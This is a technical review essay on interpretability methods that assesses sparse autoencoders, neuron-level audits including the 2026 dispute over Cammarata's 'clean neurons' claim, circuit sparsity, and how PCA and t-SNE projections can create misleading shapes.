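### Why counting latents does not count features

The researcher chooses the number of latents in an SAE before training it. An SAE with a million latents for a layer of width 4,096 will have overlapping directions whatever the network does, for the same reason that 50,000 token vectors do. The Gemma Scope team warned that many of its latents probably overlap in meaning, and that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

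A count would be more convincing if it levelled off as the dictionary grew. The effective-feature counts of Bereska and colleagues levelled off only for some SAE settings. In a study that Shi and colleagues review, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used *transcoders*, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. The number of live latents rose with the size of the dictionary.

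Bushnaq and colleagues also split the model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. When they allowed between half and four times the usual number of components, the number of live components stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. They attribute this stability to a requirement that removing any combination of components a given input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged. The trained decomposition doesn't fully meet this requirement, since a deliberate search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. A weight component is part of a computation, so even a stable count of components doesn't give the number of features stored in a layer.

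The count also depends on what the SAE is trained to preserve. Squared error rewards an SAE for describing the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they affect the output. Dan Braun and colleagues (2024) found that a standard SAE had 593 latents clustered around one such direction. A second SAE, which they trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers, had only two. After the first token of a text, replacing the activation's value along that direction with the value from another input barely changed the output.

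### Random networks and random directions

Interpretable latents are evidence about what a network has learned only if an untrained network would not produce them just as well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in one version kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). Another version used the models' weights from before training. They then trained TopK SAEs on each version, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active at once.

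They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. To score each description, the language model used it to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of texts. In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell close to chance. In the smallest models, training made a clearer difference, in line with what Bricken and colleagues had found for one layer.

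Random networks can do this well because they pass on the structure of their input. Suppose the input is x = Az, where the columns of A are feature directions and z is sparse. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WA)z, the same sparse features along new directions. A latent that responds to the word "dog" can therefore be easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

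In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one token or a few, even in the late layers. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference, and the paper doesn't claim that the trained and random networks contain the same features.

Tests with a more specific target can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves and checked whether the latents could reconstruct the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained network and 0.01 on a random one. Linear probes scored 0.98 on the trained network, so the SAEs missed some of the information. The researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, because including them raised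 the score at an early layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though probes found little information about the board there. Heap and colleagues add that chess may be a poor guide to language, where rare words naturally supply sparse and meaningful features.

Another control leaves the network alone and stops the SAE from learning properly. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted kinds of SAE on real language models. The first kept the output directions in D at their random starting values, the second kept the input weights in U at theirs, and the third let each output direction move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 from its start. According to Shi and colleagues, the restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several standard tests:

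| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These restrictions still leave the SAEs room to learn. An SAE with fixed output directions learns its input weights, which determine when each latent is active, and the first two tests depend only on when latents are active. The third kind can also learn much about directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction that training pushes it towards, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far higher than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

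The editing result is harder to explain away because it depends on the output directions. But the similar scores for ordinary and restricted SAEs come from a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tried, one of them in a Llama model, both scored near 0.5, so the test couldn't distinguish good directions from bad ones.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding test, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". They changed a few latents and checked whether this had the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence with different names. SAEs with random output directions did markedly worse than trained ones, so training does improve the directions, but the most widely used scores barely reflect this.

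### Different seeds, split latents and absorbed features

If a layer had one correct dictionary and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained from different random starting points (*seeds*) would learn the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that they don't. Braun and colleagues found the same problem in SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes conditions under which only one dictionary is possible, so either real activations don't meet those conditions or training often fails to find that dictionary.

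Two SAEs could share few latents and both be correct if the network has far more features than either SAE has latents. If each found a random 100,000 out of a million real features, they would have only about 10,000 in common. But this explanation assumes the abundance of features that the dictionaries are supposed to demonstrate. It also implies that agreement should improve as dictionaries approach the true number of features, while agreement need not improve if the activations can be divided up in many equally good ways.

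The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. A single latent in a small SAE often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, a pattern called *feature splitting*. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that latents at one size can be broken down into latents from another, so no size provides a natural set of units. In an Anthropic study of addition, the model seemed to have a separate latent for each sum, like the entries of a lookup table. An SAE can also cover a curved feature with many latents, one for each stretch of the curve. The number of latents may then reflect how many cases the researchers distinguish rather than how many properties the network stores.

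*Absorption* is a related problem, in which a general latent is inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog has the value 1 for both. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs the activation at a penalty of λ × 2. An SAE whose second latent points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well using only that latent, with a value of 1.41 and a penalty of λ × 1.41. But its "animal" latent is then inactive on texts about dogs, so anyone using that latent to find texts about animals would miss them. As with features A and B earlier, the two latents overlap (with a cosine of 0.71) although the features don't.

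Making dictionaries larger often makes absorption worse. In SAEBench, increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but increased absorption in all except the *Matryoshka* SAE. This design reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that contain it. Because the small group must reconstruct the activation alone, a specialized latent outside it can't replace a general latent inside it. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with latents for the first letter of a word. Absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance.

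Absorption is therefore partly a fault of the training objective, which better designs can correct. But the nesting that corrects it favours dictionaries with a hierarchy of general and specific latents, whether or not the network has such a hierarchy.

### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs don't fully reconstruct the activations they describe. Templeton and colleagues reported that their dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. Some of the missing part may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would find. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) examined how the error shrinks with size, using SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained fraction closely followed

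0.186 + 2.708/D^0.317

where D is here the number of latents. By this formula, about 31 per cent of the variance is unexplained with 16,384 latents and 22 per cent with a million. However large the dictionary, the unexplained part would never fall below 18.6 per cent. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, and it applies to this kind of SAE only.

The error is also partly predictable. A linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared size across inputs, and larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same inputs. The activations may contain a dense component that isn't a sum of a few features. Gao and colleagues suggested something similar after training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors, where adding latents reduced the error far more slowly than on GPT-2 activations. If such a component exists, the linear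 representation hypothesis would hold for only part of the activation. Shi and colleagues caution against attributing the remaining error to superposition, because the known limits on interference apply to recovering feature values, not to reconstructing an activation.

The percentage of variance that an SAE leaves out doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour is missing. In a 2026 study, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found, for every token, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the chance that the model produces that token. They then approximated each concept's vector with 16 of these directions, which captured only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Yet when they replaced this part of one concept's vector with the corresponding part of another's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest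 of the vector instead worked in only 5 per cent. The study used private models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication. If the result holds more widely, an SAE that leaves out a twentieth of the variance could lose much more of the model's behaviour than one that leaves out a third.

### Tests with a known answer

Artificial data lets researchers compare a dictionary directly with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". The linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. Chanin and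 Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model.

The SAEs in the benchmark have only 4,096 latents, so they can't find every feature, but none of the five designs performed perfectly even allowing for that limit. Scoring a dictionary means pairing each latent with a different true feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. In Chanin's later audit of SAE metrics, the average cosine of these pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. Each true feature has a cosine of only about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so the SAEs had learned a lot about the true directions without finding them exactly.

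SAEs that reconstructed the activations better did not necessarily learn better features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. *Matching pursuit* SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. This is closer to the decoders of compressed sensing, and it gave good reconstructions, but these SAEs lowered their error by using accidental overlaps between features and learned worse directions.

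Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap with simpler data. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs enough latents to represent each one. In one setting, where all features were equally common, two popular designs explained 67 per cent of the variance but matched only three true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. With a few common features and many rare ones, the designs recovered between 7 and 43 per cent. SAEs can thus recover features from superposition, but their success depends on how well the design matches the data, and it can't be judged from reconstruction error.

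Artificial data can also show that a test is faulty. Chanin's audit included a perfect dictionary, with 4,096 true directions and their exact values on every input. One SAEBench measure, meant to reward latents that isolate a single property, ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

All of these artificial data sets contain more features than dimensions, so they can show how well SAEs work if the superposition hypothesis is true, but not whether it is true of language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify their narrow dictionaries by stating that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. This is also an assumption, because the number of features in a language model is unknown.

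### Which claims survive

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, according to the evidence each one needs:

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a guess made without it |
| 2. Access | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated tolerance |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's direction itself, apart from its sign and scale |
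| 4. Substitution | Replacing the activation with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes the behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6. Mechanism | An explanation in terms of features predicts the results of new experiments |

Evidence at one level isn't automatically evidence at another, even a lower one. For example, an SAE could preserve a model's behaviour without finding the model's feature directions.

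SAEs have good support at the first level, since many latents help to predict named concepts. At the second level, the evidence is far from enough to establish a count. To show that a layer of width 4,096 holds more abstract features than dimensions, someone would have to show that a single decoder recovers thousands of distinct concepts, but one of the most reliable probing tests for SAEs covers only 113 data sets. The case is much stronger for tokens, because a language model's output layer regularly selects one token from a vocabulary much larger than the model's width. However, Liu and colleagues measured the lengths and overlaps of the token vectors, not how accurately each token can be recovered.

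Evidence that learned dictionaries recover a network's own features exists only where those features are known, and even there the results vary widely. In language models, the learned latents change with the random seed and the dictionary size, which is evidence against treating any particular latent as one of the network's own features.

There is only partial evidence that latents can substitute for a model's own activations. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the explanation also had to include the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and removing these errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer model with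 transcoders that had 10 million latents in total. By their measure, 39 per cent of the input's influence on the output still passed through the transcoders' errors.

For particular tasks, such as the sentences about Mary and John, experiments support the claim that the model uses the learned features to produce its output, and random directions fail the same test. The evidence is weakest for claims about a full mechanism. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

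We can say with some confidence that output layers store more tokens than they have dimensions, and that language models contain many sparse directions that people can interpret, some of which the models use. Abstract features may plausibly outnumber dimensions too, since that would explain why dictionaries keep finding new interpretable latents as they grow. But feature splitting would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from a dictionary's size which explanation is right.

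## Reading individual neurons: the 2026 dispute over superposition

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries partly because single neurons seemed too confusing to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, argued that it was mostly wrong. He thinks that nearly every neuron in a modern language model has one main function, and that he and others mistook neurons they hadn't understood for evidence of superposition.

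### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several different things, is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020) as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* later used it to explain polysemantic neurons to general readers.

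Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that the neuron detects something cats and cars share. They relied on feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images for this neuron showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious common element.

Olah and colleagues gave a second example from the network's weights. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can recover which one is present from the whole group of neurons.

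Elhage and colleagues turned this suggestion into a general explanation of polysemantic neurons in 2022. If a network has more features than neurons and uses the neurons to represent them, some neurons have to respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one possible explanation. The explanation is most convincing when the things that share a neuron are unrelated, and Cammarata disputes that they are.

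### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues took the opposite approach, choosing a feature and then looking for neurons that represent it. Their *k-sparse probes* are linear classifiers that may use only k neurons. If a probe with one neuron detects a feature well, that neuron tracks the feature closely, but if the probe needs several, the network has spread the feature across them. They tested more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

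In the middle layers, some features of the wider context, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have dedicated neurons. In the early layers, no single neuron reliably detected a phrase such as "social security". The neurons that responded to it also responded to many apparently unrelated phrases, but a sum of several neurons detected it well.

The summed activity of several neurons can identify a phrase even when no single neuron can. Suppose five neurons all respond to "social security", and each also responds to 1 per cent of other text. If those other responses are independent, all five neurons are active together on only one other input in ten billion. The network can therefore reuse the same neurons in different combinations to represent many phrases. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted the early layers this way, as sparse combinations of neurons that hold many features in superposition.

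### Neurons that branch

Cammarata published his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026 on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability start-up where he works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length. Cammarata writes that he opened the familiar grid of cat and car images, thought for a few seconds about what the images might have in common, and saw that the neuron detects a V shape.

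A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and round shapes inhibit it. A dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. If Cammarata settled on the V shape before he saw the trains and pool tables, they are better evidence for it than the cats and cars, because it predicted them. The furry legs in the 2020 description don't obviously fit the V shape.

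Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata distinguishes this grouping of similar things from superposition, which groups unrelated things that rarely occur together.

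Other neurons look polysemantic only because people describe them badly. Cammarata found one in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits. The Bengali words and the decoded addresses also contained "pr". He also blames early network designs that learned poorly. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* lists two more causes from the essay: imperfect visualization tools, and evaluations that might not distinguish a plausible explanation from a correct one.

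This approach allows many kinds of description besides nouns such as "cat". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", meaning that they often switch part of the network on or off. A neuron that fits no noun may have a simple description of this kind. But an auditor who can try more kinds of description is more likely to find one that fits by chance.

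### What the audits counted

The essay's claims about language models rest on two audits. In the first, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 hidden neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Using current AI tools, he judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons had one main meaning. A sample of this size would usually land within four percentage points of the figure for the whole model, so most of the uncertainty lies in his judgement of the neurons.

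The second audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counted neuron *poles*, the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, while about 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary, and HeadTopics notes that the figures depend on the thresholds chosen.

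Many reports compare these results with a figure of 1.7 per cent from 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI. Mowshowitz objects that the two are not directly comparable. The earlier figure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on various texts. The score was roughly the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variance.

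A neuron could fail the 2023 test and pass the 2026 one without any change in what we know about it. Suppose one main response accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activations, and many weak responses account for the rest. Even a perfect description of the main response would give a correlation of only about 0.63. A neuron with a single clear meaning could also fail in 2023 because GPT-4 described it badly, which better tools would correct. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent on the same model combines the effects of a different test and better descriptions. Separating them would require scoring both sets of explanations by the same rule.

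The two 2026 figures aren't directly comparable either, because one counts neurons and the other counts poles. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons. Counting poles also hides the simplest kind of superposition. In the earlier example with h = f₁ − f₂, two unrelated features share one number by pointing in opposite directions. Each pole has a single clear meaning, so an audit of poles would record no polysemanticity.

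### Objections

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were generally less impressed. Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic.

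The essay gives him some grounds for this. Cammarata proposes grouping a neuron's two or three meanings together, on the theory that the network treats them as similar. Under that rule, a neuron counts as polysemantic only if nobody can find a connection between its meanings.

A neuron with "one main job" can also have other jobs. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, a typical neuron responded four times as strongly to one feature as to another. Someone who examined only the strongest activations would see only the first feature and conclude that the neuron had one main job. But the network also used that neuron to compute the second feature, and the network's features were in superposition.

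Nanda also worries about completeness. A neuron that detects pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active together with another neuron, such as one for socks. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 hidden neurons in each layer, which makes about 328 million possible pairs per layer. Sparse probing had already found features that can be identified only from a combination of neurons. The model's 64 layers have about 3.3 million poles in total, so the 2 to 4 per cent that remain unexplained amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

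HeadTopics reports that in a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the InceptionV1 neuron in his main example does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. This concession makes his disagreement with the 2020 description smaller than it first seemed, because a neuron that needs both the V shape and some feature of a cat or a car is doing something more complicated than responding to any V shape.

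Many details are still missing. Cammarata promised a technical companion paper on the language-model experiments, including results from Kimi K3, a much larger model in which he reports similar findings. IBTimes UK described that paper as still to come. On 6 November, van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (2026) reported that South African experts considered the findings unverified. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) points out that Cammarata himself separates his observations from his proposed explanations and his more speculative hopes.

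### Telling generalization from packing

Recursive generalization and arbitrary packing make different predictions about the meanings that share a neuron, and researchers could test most of them on existing models.

| Observation | Arbitrary packing | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meanings on one neuron | No greater than between neurons | Clearly greater than between neurons |
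| How often the meanings occur together | Unusually rarely | No fixed prediction |
| Order of appearance in training | Meanings can appear independently | Each new meaning extends an earlier one |
| Effect on later layers | Later layers separate the meanings | Later layers treat the meanings alike |
| Larger models | Less sharing | Narrower neurons |

The last row doesn't favor either view. Cammarata cites the narrower neurons of large models in support of his, but superposition predicts the same trend, because a network with more neurons has less need to share them among features.

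Training history could be more informative. The explanation of "iy" and "diy" depends on the order in which the neuron began responding to them, and researchers can check such an order in models such as Pythia, whose developers published many intermediate versions. If the neuron responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the explanation would be wrong for that neuron, however sensible the finished grouping looked.

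Even clear evidence that neurons group related meanings would not rule out superposition, because small networks with fewer dimensions than features also give similar directions to features that occur together. Such grouping is evidence against arbitrary packing, which is only one form of superposition.

Testing the first prediction requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on finding a clever description afterwards. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. The unifying concept is that they are all manufactured in Italy. This sounds convincing once we have heard it, even though kiwifruit are grown, not manufactured. A language model that searches through thousands of themes may find one for almost any list.

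We can use fake neurons to measure how often an auditor wrongly judges a neuron to have one main job. Each fake would be a list that combines examples from two neurons chosen at random. The auditor would receive these lists mixed with the usual examples for real neurons, without being told which are fake. The false-positive rate is the share of fakes that the auditor judges to have one main job.

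The false-positive rate could change the result a great deal. Suppose the auditor passes every neuron that truly has one job, and passes 90 per cent of all real neurons. If it passes 20 per cent of the fakes, the true share of single-job neurons is about 88 per cent. That share falls to 80 per cent if it passes half the fakes, and to 50 per cent if it passes 80 per cent of them. Two random neurons may be easier to tell apart than the meanings within a truly polysemantic neuron, so the false-positive rate on real neurons could be higher than the one measured.

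The auditor should also have to commit to a description before seeing new data. For the InceptionV1 neuron, the auditor would predict its response to a plain V on an empty background, a cat with a round face and a car seen flat from the front. The "pr" neuron allows an even cleaner test, because Base64 turns "private" into "cHJpdmF0ZQ==", which doesn't contain "pr". One could encode new words with and without those letters and see whether the neuron distinguishes them. The tests should include inputs that activate the neuron only weakly, because a second meaning is most likely to show up there.

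Another useful control is a network with random weights, like those that Heap and colleagues used to test SAEs. If an auditor also judged most neurons in a random network to have one main job, the 90 per cent figure for Qwen3-32B would be weak evidence of what training does.

### Circuits made of neurons

Descriptions of neurons matter less if we can show which neurons produce a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, did this without assuming that each neuron has one meaning. A *circuit* is a set of units and connections responsible for a model's behaviour on some task. Smaller circuits are easier to study, and researchers had regarded them as a major advantage of SAEs.

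The main evidence for that advantage was the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, which needed about 100 SAE latents but far more neurons. On the same benchmark, Arora and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output and kept the most important ones. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour and concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

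The results depend heavily on which numbers count as neurons. Marks and colleagues had used the coordinates of each layer's output, just before it joins the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units inside the MLP layers, just after the nonlinear function. That function makes features more likely to line up with the hidden units, but not with the output coordinates. Arora and colleagues also used a better method of estimating contributions, so the choice of units accounts for only part of the improvement.

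They then traced a two-step task, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, it has to identify Texas and then Austin. Small groups of neurons corresponded to particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the description predicted the effect of an intervention.

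Finding a sparse circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons are used only for that task. Suppose a model the size of Qwen3-32B, with about 1.6 million hidden neurons, used a random 100 of them for each of 100,000 tasks. Each neuron would take part in about six tasks, but every circuit would still be as small as the one Arora and colleagues found. Ruling this out would require checking what the agreement neurons do on ordinary text, when the model is doing something else.

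### The narrower residual stream

Readable neurons could make superposition in the residual stream more likely. In Qwen3-32B, each layer has 25,600 hidden neurons, which read from and write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. If every neuron in a layer has a distinct meaning, the layer adds five times as many meaningful vectors as the stream has dimensions, so many of them have to overlap. Over all 64 layers, there are 320 such vectors for every dimension.

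Superposition also requires that a decoder can recover the features. The network may not need to preserve each neuron's activation separately. Later layers might use only a few thousand combinations of these activations, and the rest of the information could then be lost without hurting the network's performance.

We learn equally little about what the stream stores by examining the neurons that read from it. Suppose the months form a circle in a plane, 30 degrees apart and at distance 1 from the centre. Twelve neurons can each point towards a different month, subtract 0.9 and apply a ReLU. A neuron is active for its own month, where its input is 1 − 0.9, but stays at zero for a neighbouring month, where its input is 0.87 − 0.9. Each neuron therefore responds to only one month. The same neurons are compatible with two descriptions of the plane: it holds twelve overlapping features, one for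 each month, or it holds two quantities that don't overlap, the sine and cosine of an angle.

Researchers can use the neurons to test recovery in a trained model, because they can directly read each neuron's activation and output vector. They could try to recover all 25,600 activations in one layer from the layer's 5,120-dimensional output. If the activations were uncorrelated and had equal variance, a linear decoder could explain at most 20 per cent of their variance on average. A sparse decoder might do much better if few neurons were strongly active at once. Success would show that the layer's output holds more recoverable quantities than it has dimensions, but not that later layers use them all.

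Even at Goodfire, readable neurons don't replace other methods. Dan Balsam, its chief technology officer, described MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream, one that looks for features spanning several dimensions. In vision models, such a method represented a rabbit in a small subspace, with its ears in one place and its face in another.

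## Projections and null models: how pictures of high-dimensional data mislead

Researchers usually show a feature that spans several dimensions, such as the circle formed by the days of the week, as a flat plot. Every such plot discards most of the data's geometry, and some plotting methods add shapes that the data don't have.

### Three ways to draw a flat picture

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A plot of the first two components projects the points onto the plane that captures the most variance. This projection can shorten the distances between points but never lengthen them, so two points that coincide on the plot may be far apart in directions the plot leaves out.

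A two-dimensional plot can lose almost all of the variance in the data. If a cloud spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any two perpendicular axes hold 2/4,096 of the variance, or about 0.05 per cent, and points 45 units apart typically land about one unit apart on the plot. No plane is better than any other, but PCA will seem to find a better one when the sample is limited. With 1,000 points from this cloud, the first component would hold about 0.22 per cent of the sample's variance, nine times its true share, because PCA picks the direction in which the sample happens to vary most.

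Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the first two components usually hold much more of the variance than this. But the directions with the most variance may have nothing to do with the structure of interest. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for parallelograms among the latents of sparse autoencoders, like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form. They found much clearer parallelograms after projecting out irrelevant directions such as word length. "Woman" is two letters longer than "man", but "queen" is only one letter longer than "king", so a word-length direction distorts the parallelogram even if the gender direction is the same in both pairs.

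*t-SNE*, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. It turns the distances in the full space into a probability pᵢⱼ for each pair of points, which is high for close neighbours and almost zero for the rest. A setting called the *perplexity* determines roughly how many neighbours each point has. The method gives each pair on the map a probability qᵢⱼ in a similar way, and moves the points around to minimize

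Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ)

The method penalises the two kinds of mistake very differently. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the map separates it so far that q = 0.0001, its term is 0.046. If a pair has p = 0.0001 and the map puts it so close together that q = 0.01, its term is only about 0.0005 in size. The method therefore puts much more weight on keeping true neighbours together than on where everything else goes. It also adjusts the scale around each point to the local density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size.

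*UMAP* (2018) links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default) and lays out the resulting network in the plane, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Like t-SNE, it is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, and long distances on the map are unreliable.

### Arches and waves from a straight progression

PCA can make a simple sequence look like a curve. Suppose a text has five stages and a new feature becomes active at each stage after the first, and then stays active. With four perpendicular features, the activation vectors are

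(0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1)

Nothing here repeats or turns back. Each stage is at distance 1 from the next, and the distance from any one stage grows steadily with the number of steps. PCA gives these coordinates:

| Stage | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −0.17 |
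| 5 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The points form an arch, with the two ends raised and the middle stage at the bottom. Each component is a wave sampled at five points. The first goes through half a cycle from beginning to end, the second through a full cycle and the third through one and a half. Someone who plotted the third component against time would therefore see an oscillation, although the data do not oscillate. The arch looks like a substantial finding because the first component holds 65 per cent of the variance and the second 18 per cent. With many stages, the shares of the first three components approach 61, 15 and 7 per cent.

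The same thing happens whenever nearby items resemble each other and distant ones don't. Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes (2008) studied horseshoes in maps of the US House of Representatives based on roll-call votes. They proved that a hidden ordering, such as one from left to right, produces this shape when the data accurately measure distances only between similar members. Maxwell Shinn (2023) called the waves *phantom oscillations* and showed that they also arise when recordings contain the same single bump at slightly different times. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect them, presumably because new data of the same kind are just as smooth.

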